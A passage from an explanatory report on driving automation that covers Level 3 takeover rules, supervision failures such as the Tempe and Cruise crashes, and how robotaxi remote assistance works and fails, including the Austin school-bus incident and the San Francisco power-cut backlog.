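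The regulation deals with this by keeping the system responsible throughout the handover. The car has to brake for the obstacle itself if the driver has not yet taken over. The ten seconds are thus a period in which the car must cope alone, and a car that merely sounded an alarm and gave up would not qualify. (A severe fault is the exception, since the car may then start to stop immediately.)

The car must also check that the driver could respond to a takeover request. It must issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. While the driver is seated, it needs at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect them, it gives a warning, and it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds unless the driver responds. If the car uses all the time allowed,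 it could travel for 55 seconds after the driver falls asleep before it begins to stop, which is almost two kilometres at 130 km/h.

That delay is tolerable only because the car is supposed to be driving competently in the meantime. The checks also have a gap, because under the regulation the car can switch off its own screens but not a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices caused some of the longest delays.

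### Level 3 cars on sale and withdrawn

Few people have been able to use these systems. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first and only Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Owners bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year to use it. In Germany, Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h, which is still slow for an autobahn.

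Mercedes and BMW both had Level 3 cars on the market in April 2026, in very limited numbers, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). But BMW was dropping its system, Personal Pilot, from that year's updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, a Polish report, also says both German companies are leaving Level 3 out of the new 7 Series and S-Class. Personal Pilot and Drive Pilot are the two best-known Level 3 systems, and cars already sold may still have them.

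Mercedes says it will return with a more useful system in two or three years. BMW's head of development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, also says the two companies have left only for now.

The reasons were mostly commercial. The option cost €6,000 to €7,000 in Europe, according to S&P Global, and it often switched itself off. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Each country also has to write the UN rule into its own law. Few have, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany.

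Both companies are now concentrating on what the industry calls Level 2+ systems. These steer, change lanes and sometimes handle city streets, but the driver must watch the road and remains liable. Interia reports that BMW's new iX3 drives hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h. A separate United Nations regulation covers such systems and treats them as Level 2.

### Level 2, where nobody asks

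At Level 2, the car may not issue a takeover request, because it may not detect its own mistake. According to Interia, drivers using the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla introduced in the Netherlands in 2026 must step in when there is danger, even if the car gives no sign of a problem.

In experiments, drivers take over faster at Level 2 than at higher levels of automation. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Zhang and colleagues estimated a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2, compared with 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and above. That makes sense, since Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already. But participants know that researchers are studying them and usually expect something to happen, unlike an owner driving the same commute for the hundredth time.

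A better system can make this worse if drivers pay less attention to it. If a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 100, one error per million miles goes uncorrected. If engineers then improve the car so that it errs only once every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one error in five, two errors per million miles go uncorrected. The car and driver together are then half as safe, even though the car makes a tenth as many errors. These numbers are invented, but any tenfold improvement is cancelled out if drivers become ten times as likely to miss the errors that remain.

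### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB published the findings of its investigation in 2019.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away, far enough to stop comfortably. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

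The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator could take over. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving.

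If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 16 mph instead of 39. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.

Uber's design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator was looking down. The NTSB found that a personal phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip. The operator looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. Drivers in Gold's study, prompted by a tone, took about two seconds to begin braking.

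The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor oversight contributed. The company had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. Supervising the car was the operator's whole job, so it is hard to expect a commuter to do it better.

### Tesla's supervised systems

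NHTSA has found the same weakness among ordinary drivers. In April 2024 it closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds. In most of the crashes it analysed, the driver did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

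Five seconds was enough for most of the distracted drivers in Gold's simulator to take over when a tone alerted them. The Tesla drivers often had at least that long, but without a request to take over, many apparently never started to. The Tesla figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who noticed an error and corrected it, so they show how supervision fails but not how often.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders for drivers to pay attention. When NHTSA later closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the new reminders worked, partly because crashes had continued after the recall.

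In October 2025 the agency also began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars using it had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Among other things, the agency examined whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. If a car stops properly at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red, the driver has perhaps a second or two to react, with no earlier sign that anything is wrong.

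### Driver monitoring, longer warnings and the case against Level 3

The obvious remedy is a camera that watches the driver. It can detect closed eyes or a head bent over a phone, and it would have caught the operator in Tempe well before the crash. Drivers also seem to learn from being monitored. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, about half were keeping their eyes on the road by the third time the system switched off.

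How the car responds to inattention matters as much as detecting it. Merat's system handed control to drivers while they were looking elsewhere, and those takeovers went worse than the others. A safer system would warn the driver first and keep driving until the driver's eyes were back on the road. Tracking a driver's gaze with cameras also doesn't show whether the driver understands what is happening. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them.

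Longer warnings help when the need for a handover is predictable. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. A countdown like that would suit a motorway exit or planned roadworks. Merat's drivers needed 40 seconds to settle, and a car at 130 km/h covers 1.4 kilometres in that time. A map can provide that much notice, but the distance is beyond the range of the car's sensors. If a load falls from the truck ahead, only the car can respond in time.

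The best argument for skipping Level 3 is that a car that has to drive safely for ten seconds after asking for help, and then stop by itself if none comes, already does the most safety-critical part of a Level 4 car's job on the same road. The driver is mainly useful for getting the car moving again. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* reports that a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as Level 2, and quotes an expert who thinks the "juice isn't worth the squeeze". A company might reasonably prefer to spend that money on removing the need for a driver.

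BMW and Mercedes have instead moved to Level 2. The Tempe crash and NHTSA's findings on Autopilot count against Fleetpoint's suggestion that this avoids the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged at all times. A Level 2 driver still has to take over, often with less time and no request, and the company has made the driver responsible for noticing when to do so. Level 3 as the UN regulation defines it looks safer than Level 2 on the same motorway, but too few Level 3 cars have been on the road to compare their crash rates yet.

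Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and relying on a person only where there is time to think. But stopping a car in a live motorway lane is difficult and dangerous.

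## How remote assistance works and how it fails

The person who helps a robotaxi stopped behind a double-parked van can be in an office thousands of miles away. That person usually has time to think, which was Bainbridge's condition for relying on a human.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the tools the company's remote assistants use. Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Ed Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Markey's office published the replies in one file, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), which opens with the reply from Aurora, a self-driving truck company.

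According to Waymo's letter, the car's software requests assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, and sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Nobody in the office is watching the car until it sends a request. The request goes to an available assistant who has qualified to answer that type of question.

The assistant gets live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. If the car is stopped behind a van, rewinding might show the van's driver walking off with a parcel a minute earlier, which is much better evidence that the van is parked than its closed rear doors are.

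The exchange is mostly questions and answers. The software might send a question about which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. The assistant can also mark a lane as closed or tell the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex situations, which could include getting around a double-parked van, the assistant can propose a path.

The software keeps control of the car while it waits for advice, and can then follow the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the assistant suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which may come from any car.

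A separate Event Response Team in the United States handles crashes and deals with police and towing. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Why delay matters less for advice than for driving

In February 2026, Waymo reported median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only the connection. The whole exchange, including the time the assistant takes to look and answer, lasts "a matter of seconds" on average. If it lasts ten seconds, sending the request to the Philippines instead of Michigan makes it about 2% longer.

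A remote driver would be in a very different position, because the picture on the screen is already out of date and each command takes time to reach the car. If Waymo's delays are the same in both directions, they add 0.3 seconds in the US and 0.5 seconds abroad to the driver's own reaction time. The car covers these distances in the meantime:

| Speed | With a 0.3-second delay | With a 0.5-second delay |
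|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 metres | 0.4 metres |
| 10 mph | 1.3 metres | 2.2 metres |
| 30 mph | 4.0 metres | 6.7 metres |
| 65 mph | 8.7 metres | 14.5 metres |

Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who corrects a drift sees no change at first, turns the wheel further, and then finds that the car has made both corrections. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has identified what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

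Markey's report also treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. A delay of a tenth of a second each way is little reason for concern when a car has stopped and is requesting advice. The worst delays are a stronger reason. Waymo gave Markey median delays, which don't show how much longer the slower half of its messages take. At May Mobility, another robotaxi company, the typical delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds, but the worst is 500.

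An answer can also go out of date while the assistant is preparing it. A van whose driver is making a delivery will probably still be there ten seconds later, but a traffic light may have changed or a school bus may have put out its stop arm. Remote assistance is therefore poorly suited to questions about things that change quickly, unless the car checks again before it moves.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

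In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, including those parked or charging. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that this ratio refutes the idea that robotaxis are remote-controlled. It does, since nobody can drive 43 cars at once, but it doesn't show how well a car would manage if it requested help and got no answer.

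By November the fleet had reached 4,488 cars, which would need about 105 assistants at the same ratio. Waymo may need fewer. It told Markey that requests per mile were falling and that staffing would follow. In August it was still using staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026).

A rough estimate of the workload is possible from Hubbard's figure for California, where Waymo's cars stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, the four million miles a week that the fleet drove in February would produce

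4,000,000 × 4.9 ÷ 1,000 = 19,600 stops a week,

or fewer than two an hour for each assistant on duty. The real workload is heavier, because assistants also answer cars that haven't stopped and check whether cars are empty or clean. Requests also come in bursts, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. And small error rates add up. If every stop led to an answer and assistants got one in 200 wrong, the fleet would receive about 98 wrong answers a week.

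### What the companies told Markey

The seven companies differ most on whether their staff can ever drive the car:

| Company | Remote driving | Where the staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
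| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but it has a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla says in its letter that its staff can take direct control only when the car is doing 2 mph or less, though it says elsewhere in the letter that the car must be stationary. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, which helps on a blocked street. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its delay, which matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive remotely in service.

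Waymo's tool is more limited. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company has a comparable share of staff without US licences, though Motional makes a few exceptions for people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey argues that anyone who influences cars on American roads should have passed an American test. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules. A US licence is an imperfect check, since traffic law varies by state and an assistant in Michigan may be helping a car in Texas.

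All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't very informative, because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which would have addressed it. Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret.

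Motional's letter contains the most useful figures for double parking. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, after improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, obstacle requests would have fallen by more than 99%. But Motional gave only shares, so growth in other requests could explain part of the change. Its cars also typically have a person on board, according to Markey's report.

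There is less information on Chinese operators, and most of it is second-hand. In the newsletter article *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) says that staff at Baidu's Apollo Go and at WeRide can drive the cars remotely. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have loosened the rule. Someone responsible for three cars can plausibly monitor all of them, whereas Waymo's assistants see a car only after it requests help.

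### What the car can check

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. How much protection that gives depends on the kind of advice:

| Advice | What the car can check |
|---|---|
| A path around a van | Whether anything is in the path or about to enter it |
| An instruction to use a particular lane | Whether the lane is physically clear, but not always whether it is open to traffic |
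| An answer about what something means | Often very little |

In Waymo's video, the check works well because the car can detect the cyclist itself. An answer about what a situation means is harder to check, because the car may have requested help when its own interpretation was uncertain. If an assistant wrongly says that a school bus is not loading, the lane beside the bus may still be empty, and the cameras and lidar will detect no obstacle.

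The software could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose it puts the probability that a bus is loading at 70%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly once in 200 times. After a "No", the probability is

(0.7 × 0.005) ÷ (0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.995) = 1.2%.

If the software had started at 99%, the same answer would leave the probability at 33%, and the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. A car that treated every answer as final would drive on in both cases.

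### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo was coming the other way in the lane nearest the centre.

The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The Waymo had sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi then replied "No". The Waymo passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it. There was no crash.

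Two months earlier, Waymo had finished the recall update that gave higher priority to staying stopped for a school bus. The update probably could not help here, because the "No" indicated to the software that there was no active school bus to stop for.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. It has not said what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant took to answer or why the car accepted the reply. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing at root causes before then. The known facts still suggest several things for investigators to test.

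The wording combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. "Active signals" is also vague. An assistant might look for lights and overlook the stop arms, or even think of turn signals. A clearer question would be whether red lights were flashing or a stop arm was out, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer that would keep the car stopped. It is not known whether Waymo's assistants had that option.

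The remote assistant's view of the bus may have been poor. The bus was on the far side of the road, and the three cars that passed in the next lane drove between it and the Waymo. The Waymo was facing east early on a clear January morning, so low sun could have washed out the picture. A glance or a paused image could catch the bus's flashing lights while they were off, as with hazard lights. The stop arms do not have that problem, but they are smaller.

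The passing cars may have misled the assistant in another way. Four had passed the bus before the assistant replied. Because drivers normally stop for a loading bus, someone who had just joined the scene could reasonably have concluded from the moving traffic that the bus was not loading. But all four drivers were breaking the law. Relying on other drivers' behaviour would again have been misleading, this time for a person.

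Time pressure may also explain the error. Waymo says in its letter that it measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and that it instantly decertifies them for mistakes until they have retrained, so they have reason to be both careful and quick. The error could also have been a slip, such as choosing the wrong reply.

Markey's report persuasively uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore bad advice. The two explanations it raises, that the assistant lacked a US licence or was looking at an outdated picture, both seem unlikely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences are in the Philippines. Several cars passed the bus while it was stopped, so a picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown much the same scene. Only an unusually long delay or a frozen image would have made much difference.

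In an earlier error in San Francisco, the car also acted on information from an assistant. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes an assistant who told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously injured.

The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its Austin investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

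### Joining a scene partway through

There is little direct evidence of how well remote assistants understand a street they have only just seen. The companies measure how fast their staff respond and how often they are right, but they haven't published the results. The experiments on drivers in the previous section are the nearest substitute. They suggest that people can start acting well before they fully understand a situation, but those drivers were sitting in the car and had to control it.

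Koopman estimates that ten seconds may be enough for an alert person to take over on an empty highway, but that someone who joins when things are going badly may need 45 seconds or a minute. These figures are his expert judgement, not measurements. He adds that a remote person has less information than someone in the car, because they can't feel bumps or tell which direction a sound is coming from, and their video is sometimes poor at night.

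A remote assistant's task is usually much narrower than taking over the driving. Deciding whether a van is unloading, for example, takes less understanding than driving past it. A specific question saves time by directing the assistant's attention, but it can also cause them to miss something important. An assistant deciding whether a bus's signals are active may not notice a child waiting on the opposite pavement.

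The 3D view has a similar drawback. It shows what the software has detected, so if the software has misread the scene, the view may lead the assistant to make the same mistake. The benefit of asking a human depends on the human and the software making different mistakes. Assistants would be a better check if they formed an opinion from the raw video before looking at the 3D view.

Tiredness may also affect the assistants' answers, as it did for the radiologists mentioned earlier. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's shifts are about nine hours, and assistants can log out whenever they are tired. None of the companies gave error rates by hour of the shift, so it is unclear whether these differences matter.

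Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws on military precedent in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) to warn that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths. The comparison applies best to remote driving, but stress can also affect someone who only answers a vehicle's questions. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025), a study of how to run operations centres for self-driving vehicles, recommends building performance measures, reporting and training into every stage of handling an incident. For remote assistance, that should include tracing each wrong answer back to the question and picture that led to it.

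### Whether assistants are driving

The companies insist that their assistants do not drive. Waymo wrote in its letter that its software does all the real-time driving and can reject assistants' advice. It also wrote that assistants are not there to prevent collisions and that the car can pull over without them. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance, which separates assisting from driving.

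Miller also defends the arrangement. He argues that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and delivery drivers ring their companies when they are unsure, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. In his view, a car that detects a situation it can't interpret and requests help is better designed than one that freezes or guesses. But he criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its remote staff, and thinks cross-border operations make accountability harder.

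Markey argues that cars which rely heavily on human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public can't judge their autonomy without knowing how often they request help. He also worries about security, since staff abroad may work under foreign data-protection laws. Republican Representative Buddy Carter has also raised concerns about the overseas staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Cummings told Colorado Politics that in Washington the concerns would include live footage of the capital's streets. Waymo replied that cybersecurity is central to its design and that the car can reject any guidance it assesses as unsafe.

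Koopman accepts that Waymo's assistants don't steer, but he thinks steering is the wrong test of whether they are driving, because deciding whether a light is red is part of driving, whoever does it. Waymo describes the assistant's advice as "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help.

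That label doesn't fit well, because a Level 2 driver supervises constantly, whereas a Waymo assistant answers one question and may never see the car again. Koopman's later proposal, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, is more useful. It replaces "driver" and "assistant" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The person in Novi was a decision-maker, who could not steer but could send a stopped car past a school bus.

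May Mobility's letter supports, perhaps unintentionally, the view that remote assistants do more than supply information. Its assistants can approve choices that take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". If a car will not cross a double line around a van until a person approves it, that person decides whether the car may break its usual rule, even though the software still steers and checks for oncoming traffic.

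In California, whether a job is classed as remote driving or remote assistance determines whether the worker needs a permit. The state originally proposed requiring one for both jobs. The final rules require one only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state also changed its definitions of both jobs to match SAE's after companies objected, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

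An early version of SB 1246, a California bill, would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. With all 3,000 of its cars on the road in the state, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Such a rule makes sense if staff have to watch the cars continuously, but if they wait for questions, it would add a great deal of cost without making any individual answer more accurate.

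Liability may also depend on whether the law calls a remote human the driver. If it does, courts can apply the familiar rules on negligent driving to that person and the employer, according to an interview by Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. Companies would prefer claims about a defective product. Koopman wants the law to recognise the assistants' role in safety, but he also warns against blaming every crash on easily replaced workers, some of them abroad. In Austin, that would mean examining the company's role as well as the assistant's, because the company wrote the question and built a car that accepted the answer "No".

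## Cars stopped in the road when help comes late

When a driverless car cannot continue and nobody has answered its request for help, it stops or stays stopped. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition if the car is stopped safely. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition doesn't cover where the car stops, so a car parked at the kerb meets it, and one stopped in the middle of an intersection arguably does too.

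### Why stopping in a lane can be dangerous

Other vehicles may run into a stopped car, and the risk depends largely on how fast they are going. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and 104 metres from 65 mph. Most drivers on a city street will notice a stopped car in time, but some will not on a freeway at night or just past a bend.

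When a self-driving car stops on a slow street, the bigger danger is usually to people far from the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that cannot get past. Passengers must also choose between staying in the car and stepping out into traffic.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires a company to describe how a failing car will move a safe distance from the travel lanes, but only "to the extent practicable". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith wants the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition to include a standard that a stop must meet. Smith says that a car that just pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably Level 3 and not Level 4. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach safety without anyone's help.

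### The Cruise crash

Always moving out of the lane would be a mistake too. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

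The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars and traced the second movement to the software that classifies collisions. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to clear the lane. That is sensible if another driver has scraped the car's door. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

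Waymo's cars later made a similar error at school buses. In both cases, a car followed a rule about getting out of the way when it should have stayed still. A human driver who had felt that impact would probably have got out to look. A driverless car can do the equivalent by staying put until a remote person has checked the cameras, and perhaps until someone at the scene has looked underneath. That is clearly the right choice after hitting a pedestrian, but the car stays in the lane until the check is done.

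### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing at a dark light, then wait for the reply. Some cars stopped before the intersection with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them.

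At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission some figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes, or almost two per car, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. (A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops.)

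The figure of 1,593 is a poor measure of the disruption. As Waymo points out, it includes ordinary stops, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and stops caused by the traffic chaos. But it leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo didn't say how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, identifies 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transport, holding up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is far too low because staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

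The two filings, with a text message published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
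| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same car |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
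| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports than at any other time |

The Grant Avenue car stopped only some of the firefighters, since the first crew had arrived within four minutes of the call. The ambulance case is the most serious, but the city's filing doesn't include the patient's outcome.

Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told supervisors that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be right, because the car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark light.

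The worst two hours came after Waymo had suspended its service. A car that has stopped taking new passengers still has to park or drive back to a depot, and on the way it reaches the same dark traffic lights. Waymo brought its cars back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

### How the requests piled up

Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog caused by a spike in requests, but it has not published how many requests arrived or how long they went unanswered. A simple model with invented numbers shows how a seemingly small change in the cars' behaviour could stop half a fleet.

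A hypothetical fleet has 1,500 cars and 70 assistants, about as many assistants as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question every 30 minutes, and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer. Together the cars send 50 questions a minute, which keeps 25 assistants busy and leaves 45 free.

Then the lights go out, and each car sends a question for every five minutes it spends driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 300 questions a minute. Seventy assistants who take half a minute per question can answer only 140 a minute, so a queue forms.

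The queue does not grow for ever, because a stopped car asks no new questions. It stabilises when the cars still driving send exactly as many questions as the assistants can answer. At one question every five minutes, 140 questions a minute come from 140 × 5 = 700 moving cars. The number of stopped cars is therefore

1,500 − 140 × 5 = 800.

Of the 800 stopped cars, 70 are getting an answer and 730 are in the queue. Each car waits about 5.2 minutes for an assistant and another half a minute for the answer. It then drives for five minutes and stops again.

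| Each car asks after driving for | Time per answer | Assistants | Cars stopped | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 | 25 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 | 800 | 5.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 70 | 1,150 | 16.4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 140 | 136 | 30 seconds |

The second row shows how sharply the number of stopped cars rises. When cars request help three times as often as usual, the assistants can almost keep up and 100 cars are stopped. Doubling that rate stops 700 more. If requests increased gradually, someone watching the system would see very little wrong until it was nearly overloaded.

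The queue also forms quickly. In the model, more than 750 cars have stopped within 15 minutes of the lights going out. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb steeply.

Real queues can be worse than this one. A stopped car blocks the cars behind it, which may then request help too. If an answer takes five minutes, the intersection may have changed by the time it arrives, and the car has to send another request. If a fifth of the answers are wasted this way, the number of stopped cars rises from 800 to 940. Answering requests in the wrong order also wastes time. When three robotaxis are stopped in a line, answering the third one first doesn't let any of them move. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that they can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

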